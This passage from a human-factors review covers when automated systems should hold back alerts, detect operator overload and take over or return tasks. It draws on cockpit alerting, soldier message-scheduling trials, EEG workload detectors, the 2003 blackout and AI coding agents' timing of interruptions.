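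A go-between spares the operator that decision, but McFarlane points out that somebody then has to supervise the go-between. Scheduling is easier to supervise because the operator knows when to expect alerts. The delay is also easy to calculate. If alerts arrive at random and the system releases them every 15 minutes, they wait 7.5 minutes on average and 15 at most.

### When holding an alert is worthwhile

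A system that decides for the operator needs a rule. A simple one compares the expected cost of waiting with the cost of interrupting. The system holds an alert if:

chance that it is urgent × cost of delay < cost of interrupting

Suppose that delaying an urgent alert causes a loss of 500 and interrupting the operator causes a loss of 2, both measured in the same unit, such as minutes of work or dollars.

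1% chance of urgency: 0.01 × 500 = 5, which is more than 2, so interrupt

0.1% chance of urgency: 0.001 × 500 = 0.5, which is less than 2, so hold

The break-even point is 2 ÷ 500, or 0.4%. Put another way, the designer accepts up to 250 interruptions to avoid one harmful delay.

Whether the same alert should wait depends on the operator's situation. If the dispatcher is in the middle of a delicate switching sequence, an interruption might do 10 units of harm instead of 2. The break-even point then rises to 2%, and the alert with a 1% chance of urgency should wait. The rule also leaves out the harm from the later notification, which may interrupt something too. If that harm is 0.5 units, holding the alert avoids only 1.5 units, and the break-even point in the original example falls from 0.4% to 0.3%.

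The hard part is estimating the chance that an alert is urgent. Urgent cases are rare among minor alerts, so it takes a lot of history to tell 1% from 0.1%. If none of the last 300 alerts of some kind was urgent, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is approximately 3 divided by the number of alerts. To be reasonably sure the rate is below 0.4%, the designer would need about 750 alerts without an urgent one. New equipment has no such record, and a major disturbance may make the old record misleading.

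### Setting a maximum wait

A time limit reduces the damage when the estimate is wrong. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied a method called bounded deferral in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* (2005). If the person is busy when an alert arrives, the system holds it until they are free or a maximum wait runs out.

Horvitz and colleagues analysed logs from 113 Microsoft employees over three working days to find out how long people would have to wait. The employees had set their own rules for when they counted as busy, based on signs such as computer activity and nearby conversation. The logs contained 4,803 busy spells, which averaged 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within one or two minutes.

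Horvitz and colleagues regard these lengths as an upper limit on the wait, because an alert can arrive partway through a busy spell. That is true of any single spell but not of the average. An alert that arrives at a random moment is more likely to land in a long spell than in a short one, just as a passenger who turns up at random is more likely to hit a long gap between buses. The average wait for an alert that arrives during a busy spell is:

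(mean² + standard deviation²) ÷ (2 × mean)

The spells lasted 43.12 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 51.79 seconds, which gives an average wait of about 53 seconds. This is longer than the average spell but short enough for most office messages.

Horvitz and colleagues also examined a week of email for two employees. A maximum wait of four minutes would have cut the alerts that reached them while busy from 20 to 4 for one, and from 80 to none for the other. Nobody experienced these delays, so the calculations, which are based on logs, can't show whether the employees would have worked better.

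Busy spells in a control room can be much longer, and the operator at 133% never becomes free. Deferral depends on a free moment, so under those conditions every held alert waits for the maximum time and then interrupts anyway. The limit still keeps alerts from getting lost.

*Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption* (Achlioptas and Horvitz, 2005) gives a general mathematical treatment of how long the limit should be, but simple arithmetic shows the basic trade-off. Suppose a busy operator has a 50% chance of becoming free in any given minute, and that an alert does 2 units of harm if it interrupts a busy operator but 0.5 if it reaches a free one. Waiting another minute then avoids about 50% × 1.5 = 0.75 units of harm on average. Now suppose the alert has a 0.1% chance of being urgent, and that delaying an urgent alert does 100 units of harm in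 the first minute, another 500 in the second and another 1,000 in the third. The expected harm from waiting is 0.1 in the first minute, 0.5 in the second and 1 in the third. Only the third exceeds 0.75, so the system should wait up to two minutes and then interrupt.

If the chance of a free moment fell to 5% a minute, waiting would be worth only 0.075, and the system should interrupt at once. The system has less reason to wait when the operator is going to stay busy, unless interruptions have also become much more disruptive.

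### Cockpits and process plants

Airliners have held back alerts for decades. On the Airbus A320, the warning computer withholds many minor alerts from the time the pilots set takeoff power until the aircraft reaches about 1,500 feet. It withholds them again from about 800 feet on approach until the aircraft has slowed on the runway. Engine fires and other serious failures still trigger alerts. At high speed on the runway, stopping can be more dangerous than taking off with a minor fault, and an unexpected chime might prompt a pilot to stop.

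The A320's rule uses flight phase as a good enough guide to the pilots' workload, so the system doesn't have to estimate workload directly. Pilots can learn the rule in training, and the wait normally lasts minutes. The alert appears when the phase ends if the fault is still there. Otherwise, the pilots may not hear of the fault during the flight, so the rule defers some alerts and suppresses others.

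The main alarm standards for process plants, ANSI/ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart IEC 62682, use "suppression" more broadly, for anything that keeps an active alarm from the operator. This includes shelving by the operator, automatic suppression based on the plant's state, and taking an alarm out of service, such as during maintenance. Where a plant allows shelving, the standards call for a time limit, a list of everything currently shelved and a record of each use. Without a time limit, an alarm could stay silent long after the shift of the person who shelved it has ended.

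These forms of suppression depend on the plant or on somebody's decision, not on how busy the operator is. The same safeguards would suit deferral just as well, and are arguably more important there, because the operator has never seen the alert and cannot remember to ask about it.

Plants also use a very short deferral called an on-delay. An alarm with a 15-second on-delay sounds only if the reading stays out of range for that long. The delay helps operators avoid false alarms, because a reading that returns to normal after two seconds was probably noise, but it also makes every genuine alarm 15 seconds late.

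### The Communications Scheduler

Some of the most detailed experiments on deferral concern the Communications Scheduler, the soldiers' message system in Feigh and colleagues' taxonomy. Honeywell Laboratories built it for the US Army, which expected networked radios to bring soldiers on foot more messages than they could follow. Sensors on the body estimate the soldier's workload. When workload is high, important messages still come over the radio, while minor ones arrive silently as text. The soldier can read the text at once but doesn't have to, so in practice most of it waits.

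#### The simulator trials

In *Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State* (2004), Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues tested an early version with 12 men who had some experience of shooting games. Each led a platoon through a hostile city in a computer game. They had to reach an objective, shoot enemies without hitting their own side, and deal with radio messages.

This version could play a message at once, play a louder warning tone first, show the message as text, or hold it until the mission was over. After playing a message, it used brain signals to estimate whether the participant had taken it in, and could repeat it if not.

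Under high workload, participants understood the messages better with the scheduler on. They also responded correctly to more messages, but this difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.14). They took longer to reach the objective, partly because the tones sometimes made them stop and wait for the message. The scheduler repeated 71.6% of the messages that participants had failed to answer properly, and participants acknowledged 95% of those repeats. It also repeated 23.7% of the messages they had already acknowledged.

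The next trial had much stronger results. In *The Communications Scheduler* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2005), 14 participants did similar tasks with very heavy radio traffic, most of which arrived while enemies were shooting at them. A few messages were vital, such as an order to wait at a certain place, and anyone who missed one walked into an ambush. With the scheduler on, participants responded correctly to twice as many messages and answered more than twice as many questions about mission-critical information, and their ability to fight did not suffer.

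#### The field trial

The scheduler then went outdoors. In Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues (2012), in *Considering Etiquette in the Design of an Adaptive System*, eight men with no military experience walked around a field wearing a cap that recorded brain activity, a heart sensor and a backpack computer. Each played a platoon leader with five tasks:

- walk a familiar route
- keep running totals of the civilians, enemies and friendly soldiers reported to him, ignoring reports meant for two other platoon leaders
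- remember which of his three squads was ready to move, and order it forward once the other two were in position to protect it
- solve a maths problem that appeared on a handheld device twice a minute
- follow the overall situation from low-priority messages, which arrived only in the busy periods

Participants received an average of 3.8 messages a minute in quiet periods and 8.7 in busy periods. When the sensors indicated high workload, the scheduler sent the low-priority messages to the handheld device as text. All participants did the tasks both with and without the scheduler.

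*Neuro-Physiologically-Driven Adaptive Automation to Improve Decision Making Under Stress*, a 2006 conference paper by Dorneich, Ververs and colleagues, reports the same number of participants, the same ages and matching results. The two publications almost certainly describe one trial and should count as one piece of evidence. The table combines their figures for the busy periods with those from the second simulator trial.

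| Trial | Measure | Scheduler off | Scheduler on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 14 people | Correct responses to messages | 57 of 143 (40%) | 114 of 143 (80%) |
| Simulator, 14 people | Correct answers about mission-critical information | 22 of 84 (26%) | 49 of 84 (58%) |
| Field, 8 people | Accuracy of running totals | 67.4% | 95.7% |
| Field, 8 people | Accuracy in moving squads | 68.2% | 95.8% |
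| Field, 8 people | Time to respond to a maths alert | 8.6 seconds | 3.8 seconds (not significant) |
| Field, 8 people | Correct answers about low-priority messages | 30% | 0% |

With the scheduler on, participants in the field also rated busy periods as less demanding on every NASA-TLX scale except physical demand. In quiet periods, the scheduler made no significant difference to either accuracy measure.

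#### Why awareness rose in one trial and fell in the other

The simplest explanation is that the trials measured awareness of different things. The questions in the second simulator trial covered mission-critical information, which the scheduler was designed to convey, while those in the field trial covered the low-priority messages it had deferred.

The simulator version also repeated important messages that participants seemed to have missed, and marked the most important with an icon and sometimes a written summary. Descriptions of the field version mention a louder tone but no repeats. Some of the improvement in the simulator probably came from the repeats, icons and summaries rather than from deferral, but the trial cannot separate the effects because it switched everything on or off together.

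The timing of the field questions also matters, because they came at the end of each busy period, before participants had caught up. According to the 2006 paper by Dorneich and colleagues, participants had not had time to read the deferred messages. According to the 2012 article, they chose to ignore the messages in favour of more important tasks. In either case, a score of 0% measures what they knew at the end of about five busy minutes, not whether they would have known as much as anyone else after reading the messages.

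They also lost little, because without the scheduler they answered only 30% of the questions and so were already missing most of the low-priority information. With the scheduler, accuracy on the main tasks rose by nearly 30 percentage points. Dorneich and colleagues conclude that this trade-off is acceptable only for short periods when a person is overloaded.

This reading is reasonable, but the evidence is thin. Eight people took part and, because of logging problems, only five have awareness scores. The trial also didn't test always sending low-priority messages as text, whatever the person's workload. That rule needs no sensors and might have produced the same improvement in the busy periods.

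### An hour with 15 alerts held

The soldiers' busy periods lasted about five minutes, and quieter ones followed. In the running example, the operator stays busy. Suppose the system holds the 15 least urgent of the hour's 40 alerts and delivers them in the next hour.

This hour: 25 events × 2 minutes = 50 minutes, a load of 83%

Next hour: 15 held events × 2 minutes = 30 extra minutes

If another 40 events arrive in the next hour, the operator faces 110 minutes of work, a load of 183%. The load would be 100% with 15 new events, and would stay within the 70% rule of thumb only with 6 or fewer.

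If the system holds another 15 alerts in the second hour, the operator again has 80 minutes of work, from 25 new events and the 15 old ones. To keep the work at 50 minutes every hour, the system would have to keep holding the old alerts as well. By the end of an 8-hour shift, 120 alerts would be waiting, which is four hours of work for the next operator.

Deferral is therefore a poor remedy for steady overload. It works much better when the workload is uneven, as it is for the German power dispatchers, whose long dull periods alternate with sudden emergencies. Moving minor tasks from the emergencies to the dull periods relieves both overload and underload.

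Waiting can also slightly reduce the total work. If 5 of the 15 held problems clear up by themselves, the extra work falls from 30 minutes to 20. Several alerts about the same machine may take less time to handle together than separately. But a problem that has cleared up can still matter. A pump that stops and restarts five times in an hour probably needs a mechanic, and a system that drops each alert when the pump restarts would hide that pattern from the operator.

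A backlog of deferred messages can also prolong the deferral. The Communications Scheduler kept sending minor messages as text until workload had fallen and the soldier had read all the deferred messages and pressed a button to confirm that he had. Dorneich and colleagues had a good reason for this, since a spoken message can be confusing if earlier ones are still unread. But a soldier who never catches up will keep receiving minor messages as text, the form that is easiest to ignore.

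### What can change while an alert waits

A held alert can become urgent when other conditions change. Suppose a transformer's cooling fan fails on a mild morning, and the system holds the alert. At noon a power line trips, and the transformer has to carry extra load. The alert is now urgent, but a system that sets priorities only on arrival will keep holding it. The field trial could not test this problem because the experimenters had fixed each message's priority in advance.

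Alerts that seem minor individually can also be urgent in combination. Suppose a security centre receives three: a failed login, a new administrator account and an unusually large file transfer. Each alone has a 0.1% chance of being urgent, so the expected cost of delaying it is 0.5, and a system that applies the rule to one alert at a time holds all three. But together they look like a break-in. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected cost of delay is 25, more than twelve times the cost of interrupting.

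Showing only one of the three alerts could be worse than holding them all, because the analyst may look at the failed login, find nothing unusual and close the case. Whenever a new alert arrives, the system should therefore reassess the alerts it is holding and those the operator has already seen. This takes computing time but none of the operator's time, although it works only for combinations the software can recognise. An experienced analyst who saw all three alerts might recognise a combination that nobody had programmed the software to detect.

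### Silence and the 2003 blackout

Even when the system defers exactly the right alerts, the operator sees fewer of them, and people tend to take a lack of alerts as a sign of safety. The blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows how dangerous that can be. A joint US-Canadian task force traced its start to the area around Cleveland, Ohio.

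At about 2:14 that afternoon, the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, the local power company, and nothing alerted the operators to the failure. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major power lines sagged into trees and shut down without setting off an alarm. Technical staff restarted the failed computers but did not discuss the alarms with the operators. Outside callers reported signs of trouble that didn't match what the operators saw on their screens. By the time the operators realized their alarms weren't working, they had little time left. Shortly after 4:05, another line failed and the collapse spread beyond Ohio.

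This was a software fault, not a decision to defer alerts. It is relevant because a control room looks much the same when alarms are broken, when the system is holding alerts, and when nothing is wrong. Silence also misled the Northwest crew in Detroit. A warning should have sounded when they tried to take off without flaps, but investigators found that it had no electrical power.

A system that defers alerts has to let the operator tell whether silence means that nothing is wrong, that alerts are being held, or that the alarm system has failed. It could show this with one line in a fixed place, such as "Alarms working. 12 held, oldest 9 minutes." If the time on that line stops changing, the operator knows that the alarm system has failed. The line takes a second or two to read, and it lets an operator with a free moment open the list early. A separate program should produce the line, because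 a crashed alarm system cannot be relied on to report its own crash.

### Helping operators catch up

When the busy period ends, the operator has to deal with the held alerts and also find out what else has changed. St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, describe laboratory versions of an air defence task in which people watched a map for significant changes, such as an aircraft turning towards them or switching on its targeting radar. After an interruption of 30 or 120 seconds, unaided people missed as many as 48% of the changes that occurred during it. They also missed 30% while watching continuously, so the interruption accounted for only some of the misses.

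Replaying the missed period at high speed worked worse than having no tool. The viewer still has to spot the changes unaided, and misses what is happening now while watching the replay.

St. John and Smallman recommend that software detect the changes, report them unobtrusively, give an overview that helps people set priorities, and keep the main display uncluttered while making details easy to reach. Their tool, CHEX, lists changes in a table beside the map. Each row gives the aircraft's number, the time and a brief description. Users can sort the table by importance or time and select a row to circle that aircraft on the map. In one experiment, people took 29% longer to find critical changes when the software circled every changed aircraft on the map than when they used CHEX.

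Hiding details is not always best. When people supervised a mission instead of an airspace, they did better if new messages appeared on the map immediately and only old ones stayed hidden until requested. St. John and Smallman suggest that clutter matters less to someone who has just returned from an interruption, because catching up is then their main task. They helped design the tools and ran the experiments, so independent tests would be valuable.

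A similar table would suit deferred alerts. Sorting by urgency puts a fire above a weak battery, while sorting by time might show that a voltage drop came before three equipment failures, which suggests a common cause. Each row should also show whether the problem is still present. At 5 seconds a row, the operator could scan 15 held alerts in 75 seconds before starting on the 30 minutes of work they require.

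### When an AI agent should interrupt

Developers who use AI agents face the same question of timing. McFarlane's operator with eight software agents was hypothetical in 2002, but one developer can now run several coding agents at once, any of which may stop to ask for something.

In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), Kevin Pu and colleagues had 18 programmers use an assistant that waited for requests and versions that offered help unasked. Unrequested help made the programmers more efficient but also disrupted their work. It disrupted them less when the interface showed the assistant's presence and what it was working on.

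The timing of an interruption also seems to matter. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), Nadine Kuo and colleagues followed 15 developers for five days while an assistant offered suggestions about code quality. Developers engaged with 52% of the suggestions that came at a natural break, such as just after saving a finished set of changes, and dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task. This supports waiting for a break, though the suggestions made at different moments may have differed in usefulness. Ignoring a suggestion has little consequence, so the result may not apply to requests for permission.

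When an agent has a question, it can ask now, wait for the user, or continue on its best guess and report the guess later. It can adapt the deferral rule to compare asking with guessing. Suppose an agent isn't sure which of two file formats the user wants. If its guess has a 10% chance of being wrong and a mistake means 40 minutes of rework, guessing leads to an average of 4 minutes of rework. Asking is better if the interruption would set the user back 2 minutes. If the chance of a mistake is only 1%, the average falls to 0.4 minutes, and the agent can carry on and mention its choice at the end.

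The calculation assumes that the user can undo the mistake. If the agent's next step is to delete a database, it should not act on a guess just because the user is busy. It can put the request in a list and work on something else, but it has to wait for the user's answer before deleting the database.

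## How a system decides that the operator is overloaded

A system can take over tasks, condense information or delay alerts all the time, or only when the operator needs relief. A permanent aid is easier to learn and can't switch on at the wrong moment. But all three strategies have drawbacks, such as lost practice, hidden details and delayed alerts, and a permanent aid has them even when the workload is low.

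*Mitigation Strategy Design for Optimal Augmented Cognition Systems*, by Regli, Tremoulet and colleagues, describes a prototype control system for Tomahawk missiles. Tabs change colour when a mission needs attention, and the operator clicks on a tab to find out what to do. This works well until several tabs change colour at once and the operator has to click back and forth to find the most urgent action. Regli and colleagues therefore designed a panel that lists all the waiting actions. It appears only when sensors indicate high workload, because it would clutter the screen at other times.

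A part-time aid like this panel needs a trigger. The main kinds of trigger differ in what they measure, how fast they respond and how they fail.

| Trigger | What the system uses | Speed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's request | A button press or spoken command | At once, but only after the operator asks | An overloaded operator doesn't notice the overload or has no time to ask |
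| Performance | Errors, response times, unfinished work | After the work has begun to suffer | Extra effort hides the strain, or the system doesn't know the right answer |
| Brain and body signals | Electrical rhythms, blood oxygen, heart rate, pupils | Seconds to about a minute | Movement or a change of person distorts the reading |
| Task or mission phase | The step that the operator or mission has reached | At once, or ahead of time | A normally easy phase turns out to be hard |
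| Conditions in the environment | Traffic, weather, altitude, threats | At once, or ahead of time with a forecast | The same conditions overload one person and not another |

### Triggers that need no sensors on the operator

Sometimes the system cannot observe the operator's performance, which seems the obvious thing to measure because the aid is meant to protect it. Zhou and Liao (2023), in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, give the example of people who check images of construction sites for hazards. Someone who overlooks an unprotected electrical panel looks much like someone who has correctly decided that the scene is safe, and nobody knows the right answer at the time.

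Performance triggers work better when the system can check whether the operator's answers are correct. Zhou and Liao describe a 2009 experiment by Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser in which a target-recognition program switched on according to how well participants detected changes. Participants had lower workload and better situation awareness than when the program was always on or always off. This is good evidence that intermittent help can be better than constant help. But the experimenters knew exactly when each change occurred, and that information is rarely available in a real control room.

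Counting unfinished work avoids this problem, but it can be slow. In the running example, the backlog grows by 10 events an hour, so a system that waits for 5 unfinished events will not step in for half an hour. Counting arrivals is faster, because 10 new events in 15 minutes amount to 40 an hour, or a load of 133%, before a long queue has formed.

A trigger based on the phase of work can act even earlier. Airliners hold back minor alerts during takeoff without checking whether the pilots are busy, because pilots are nearly always busy then. Outside such well-defined phases, the system has to work out what the operator is doing. Feigh and colleagues describe SEDAR, a program for roof designers that infers the current task from the objects a designer picks from its menus and adapts its comments to that task. Such a program receives no input to infer from while the operator is thinking or talking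 on the phone.

Conditions outside the operator can also justify intervention without an estimate of workload. *Supporting Real-time Cognitive State Classification on a Mobile Individual* (Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues, 2007) describes a system tested on an F-16 fighter that calculates how soon the aircraft will drop below a minimum altitude chosen by the pilot. If the time gets too short, the system assumes that the pilot cannot respond, whether unconscious, distracted or busy with another warning, and pulls the aircraft up. Ordinary overload is harder to infer this way, because a level of traffic that overloads a trainee may be comfortable for an instructor.

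### Brain and body signals

Sensors on the operator could fill this gap by measuring how that individual is coping at a given moment, and might detect trouble before the operator makes a mistake.

One of the best-known measures is NASA's engagement index, which uses the strength of three frequency bands in an EEG recording:

engagement = beta ÷ (alpha + theta)

Beta activity is associated with alertness and focus, alpha with relaxed wakefulness and theta with daydreaming, so a higher index suggests more engagement. NASA designed the index for periods of about a minute. In laboratory tests by Dorneich and colleagues, the index distinguished intense virtual combat from rest over several minutes, but not reliably over periods shorter than ten seconds, even though an operator can receive and misread an alert in that time.

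The brain's electrical signals are weak, and blinks, speech, muscle movements, swinging cables and nearby electrical equipment can drown them out. People's brains also respond differently to the same task, so a formula based on group averages may be wrong for an individual. Many systems therefore use recordings from the intended operator to train a classifier, a program that learns to tell one state from another.

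A low reading of brain activity can come from an idle operator or an overwhelmed one. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Ryan McKendrick and colleagues in which activity at the front of the brain rose as memory tasks got harder, then weakened once the tasks exceeded the person's capacity. A system that treats low activity as spare capacity would give an overwhelmed operator more to do.

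Regli and colleagues report that some participants in a test became so overloaded that they effectively gave up. Their workload readings fell, and the system responded by sending them more tasks. A second sensor, measuring arousal or engagement, could have shown that these people weren't ready for more work. But adding sensors creates more combinations of readings to interpret. Regli and colleagues mapped five readings to possible mental states and found a few combinations for which they couldn't confidently choose a response.

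### How accurate the detectors are

The Communications Scheduler, the soldiers' message system, has one of the few workload detectors tested outdoors on people who were moving around. Dorneich and colleagues report that the detector classified workload correctly more than 70% of the time for all eight participants, and up to 95% of the time for some. They trained it on five to ten minutes of EEG at each of two workload levels, recorded during periods that imitated the later test. Accuracy was nearly identical for the two men who wore a laboratory EEG system and the six who wore a lighter headset.

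These results are impressive for people walking around a field, but the detection task was fairly easy. The detector only had to distinguish between two workload levels that the experimenters had set far apart, in a person whose data it had just been trained on. Busy periods lasted about five minutes and quiet ones about two, so a detector that always output "high" would be right about 71% of the time if every moment counted equally. Busy periods also had more radio traffic, so the detector may partly have picked up signs of listening and talking.

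Detectors tend to be less accurate on new people. *Feasibility of an EEG based dynamic suboptimal cognitive monitoring for field neuroergonomics* tested classifiers for four mental states, including mind wandering and withdrawal of effort, on EEG from ten people. Accuracy fell for people whose data had not been used in training. A control room could train a separate classifier for each operator, but it would have to train new ones as staff changed, and perhaps as the job changed.

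Predicting a good moment to interrupt is difficult even for systems that don't use brain sensors. Feigh and colleagues cite a 2005 system that combined bodily measurements with a model of the task and matched people's own judgements 78% of the time. Those judgements may be wrong, so the system could be right in some cases where the two differ.

#### AdaptiveCoPilot

Wen and colleagues tested a newer approach, in which a language model chooses how to help the pilot. Eight licensed pilots worked through nine procedures from a preflight checklist in a virtual-reality Black Hawk helicopter. Only one was a Black Hawk pilot, and five flew light aircraft for recreation. Near-infrared sensors recorded changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain. A classifier used ten seconds of this data at a time to label the pilot's working memory, perception and attention as underloaded, optimal or overloaded.

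The language model used these labels, the current step and the direction of the pilot's gaze to choose the form of guidance and how much detail to give. It could point out a control with a ghostly hand, speak an instruction, show text or combine these. An overloaded pilot was supposed to get mainly visual cues about essential actions. Each pilot also did the procedures under two other conditions, one with guidance in a random form and one with only the checklist and a display for correcting errors.

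| Measure | Result with adaptive guidance |
|---|---|
| Working memory in the "optimal" state | More often than with random guidance or the checklist |
| Perception in the "optimal" state | More often than with the checklist, less often than with random guidance |
| Attention in the "optimal" state | No significant difference |
| Errors | More than with the checklist, about the same as with random guidance |
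| Completion time | No significant difference |

Pilots using only the checklist made about 36% fewer errors than they did with adaptive guidance. Wen and colleagues suspect that the guidance made the pilots complacent. The paper's abstract and conclusion say that adaptive guidance shortened the task, but its statistics don't support this.

The improvement in working memory is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the same classifier identified when a pilot was in the optimal state and steered the guidance. Any systematic error it made would have affected both. An independent measure, such as a secondary task, would have been more convincing. The language model also made errors, often confusing problems of attention with problems of perception. Eight pilots, two of them with some unusable brain data, are too few to settle whether the idea works, but the errors are a reason not to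 judge an aid by brain readings alone.

### Why most activations can be false

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong most of the times it switches on. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator is overloaded 10% of the time, and that a detector is right 80% of the time both when the operator is overloaded and when they aren't. In 100 one-minute readings:

10 overloaded minutes × 80% = 8 correct activations

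90 other minutes × 20% = 18 false activations

8 ÷ (8 + 18) = 31%

Only about 31% of the activations come during real overload, because the operator spends much more time in the normal state. Over an 8-hour shift, the detector would signal overload in about 125 separate minutes and be wrong in 86 of them.

The result depends on accuracy and also on how common overload is.

| Accuracy in both states | Activations that are correct, if overload occurs 10% of the time | Activations that are correct, if overload occurs 50% of the time |
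|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | 70% |
| 80% | 31% | 80% |
| 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 95% | 68% | 95% |

Experiments usually include plenty of high workload, because otherwise there would be little to study. A detector that looks dependable in a trial can therefore become a nuisance in a quiet control room, even if it is equally accurate there, because overload is rarer and a larger share of its detections are false.

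The detector is more reliable when it stays off. In the original example, it is off for 74 of the 100 minutes, and the operator is overloaded in only 2 of those.

Requiring a second sign of overload reduces the false activations. Suppose the system also monitors the queue of events, and this measure is also right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the first's. If both must indicate overload, the system switches on correctly in 6.4 minutes out of 100 and falsely in 3.6, so 64% of its activations are correct. However, it detects only 64% of the overloaded minutes instead of 80%. The errors are also unlikely to be fully independent, since a long phone call could both distort the brain signal and let the queue grow.

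How much a false activation matters depends on what it sets off. Opening a small panel unnecessarily is mildly annoying, but holding an alert unnecessarily could delay a repair. Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces*, rate possible changes by how strongly they affect workload and how much they disrupt the operator. For example, preselecting a recommended answer and minimising everything except the most urgent tasks both have a strong effect, but the first is moderately disruptive and the second highly disruptive. Their design uses more changes, and more disruptive ones, as the operator moves further from a manageable workload. This graduated response is sensible when detection is unreliable, though Kohn and colleagues say it still needs validation.

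### Who should decide

If detectors make so many mistakes, it may seem better to let operators ask for help. In this approach, called adaptable automation, the system's share of the work changes during operation when the operator requests it. In adaptive automation, the system changes its share without a request. Researchers have argued about the two approaches for decades.

One argument for adaptable automation is that operators know things that sensors may miss. A dispatcher may see a storm coming, feel tired after a bad night or want to practise a procedure by hand. Feigh and colleagues describe Miller and Parasuraman's argument for delegation, in which a supervisor decides which tasks to hand over, how the automation should do them and how closely to check the results. Another advantage is that operators aren't surprised by help they have asked for.

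Asking for help takes time and attention when the operator has little of either. Kohn and colleagues, who designed an interface for controlling swarms of drones, argue that such interfaces "cannot wait on human intervention". People also tend to be overconfident about their own performance and workload, according to research cited by Zhou and Liao. Feigh and colleagues note, from an experiment by Tulga and Sheridan, that very busy people stop planning ahead. Overloaded operators may therefore postpone the request that would give them time to plan.

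The time an operator spends asking for help depends on how much each request covers. If the operator in the running example spends 15 seconds requesting help with each of 30 events, the requests take 7.5 minutes an hour. One instruction such as "restart tripped pumps until the end of the storm" could cover the same events in 15 seconds. Operators can give broad instructions like this before they get busy, which weakens the argument that help from adaptable automation always comes too late. Instructions given in advance don't help with an emergency that nobody expected.

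With adaptive automation, the operator doesn't have to ask for help, but the system can cause what researchers call automation surprises. Mathan, Dorneich and Whitlow warn in *Automation Etiquette in the Augmented Cognition Context* that operators can miss unwanted actions if they don't know what mode the system is in. For example, a soldier who stops hearing routine messages might not know whether the Communications Scheduler is holding them or his colleagues have stopped sending them. Finding out is extra work that the system has created during a busy period.

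#### Direct comparisons

Experiments that compare the two approaches don't agree. In a 2006 study in *Human Factors* by Nathan Bailey and colleagues, participants monitored gauges, managed resources and did a tracking task that could switch between manual and automatic control. EEG signals triggered the switch in one experiment, and participants made it themselves in another. People with the EEG-based system reported lower workload, were more aware of the gauge settings and managed resources better. But the comparison was between two separate experiments, and the simple switch participants used was only a basic form of adaptable automation.

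Jürgen Sauer, Chung-Shan Kao and David Wastell got a different result in 2012, when 36 people operated a simulated process plant in quiet and in stressful noise. The automation changed in response to events, in response to the participant's performance, or at the participant's request. None of the three methods led to clearly better performance than the others. People who controlled the automation themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose performance triggered the changes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

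The two studies used different tasks and triggers, so they don't really contradict each other. People may plausibly dislike a machine reacting to their mistakes more than they dislike it reacting to a signal they can't feel. Neither study used professionals doing their own jobs, and neither shows that one approach is generally better.

A designer can combine these approaches. The air traffic assistant CODA, for example, asks for approval in one mode and announces its actions in another. In most control rooms, it would be reasonable to let the operator request help at any time, have the system suggest help when load is rising, and allow unrequested changes only for tasks that are easy to reverse or when a danger leaves no time to ask.

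### Switching back and forth

A system that responds to every change in estimated load can disrupt the operator. Suppose it starts helping whenever the estimate exceeds 85% and stops whenever it falls below. If the next readings are 84%, 86%, 83% and 87%, the help turns on, off and on again, although the operator's situation has hardly changed. Each switch leaves the operator unsure whether they or the system is responsible for the next task.

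Separate thresholds prevent most of this. If help starts above 85% but stops only below 70%, the system switches on once in that sequence and stays on. Thermostats work the same way to keep boilers from restarting every few seconds. A minimum duration, such as ten minutes, protects further when readings swing widely.

The system can also smooth the readings. Mathan and colleagues combined several bodily signals, which gave a steadier estimate than any one of them, and later used the most frequent classification over a set period. A longer period makes the classification more stable but delays the response. If the system took a reading every ten seconds and changed its classification only when three of the last five readings agreed, help would start at least 20 seconds after the first reading that indicated overload.

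Even with these measures, the system can keep switching its help on and off, because successful help removes the overload that triggered it. In the running example, the operator's load is 133% without help and 50% when the system takes 30 events an hour. Since 50% is well below the lower threshold, the system would hand the events back. Load would return to 133%, and the system would take them again. A minimum duration would only slow this cycle.

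The system should instead estimate what the operator's load would be without its help. While 40 events an hour arrive, that load would be 133%, so the system should keep helping. When arrivals fall to 21 an hour, the operator can handle all of them at a load of 70%, and the system can safely return the work.

A system that can count the operator's tasks can calculate how they would cope without help, but a brain sensor can measure only how they are coping while they have it. Mathan and colleagues therefore used sensors to turn several aids on, and used events in the task to turn them off. A belt that guided soldiers by vibration kept working until they reached their destination, and the Communications Scheduler kept deferring messages until the soldier confirmed that he had caught up.

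### Handing work back

When a system stops helping, the operator has to take back the work it had taken over, possibly after losing track of what has been happening. Stopping at a bad time can therefore do more harm than starting at a bad time, and pilots have had accidents after an autopilot disengaged unexpectedly. Even so, Feigh and colleagues found that researchers had paid much less attention to how long help should last and when it should end than to when it should start.

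Advance notice that tasks are coming back gives the operator time to prepare. A message such as "Pump restarts return to you in 5 minutes" lets a dispatcher finish a phone call and look at the pumps first. The notice should also list what the system has done and what remains. Where possible, the system should finish the tasks it has started and hand over only new ones. Otherwise the operator may have to sort out several half-finished tasks at once, even at a quiet time.

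Work can go to someone other than the person who had it before. In the soldiers' system, a program used information on the network to prepare medical evacuation requests. If it needed clarification, the platoon leader could pass the rest of the exchange to a less busy colleague. In a control room, the system could offer an unfinished task to a second operator.

An operator also needs a quick way to say "not yet". The system should not treat an unanswered notice as agreement, because the operator may be too busy to read it. It should keep the routine tasks it can still do safely. If it can't continue, it needs an option that doesn't depend on the operator's reply, such as alerting a colleague or bringing the equipment to a safe stop.

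## When the three strategies are used together

A single system can take over tasks, summarise events and hold alerts at once. This can reduce the operator's load more than any one strategy alone, but the operator then has to judge the system's work from summaries and alerts that the system itself has selected.

### A cyber-defence design for submarines

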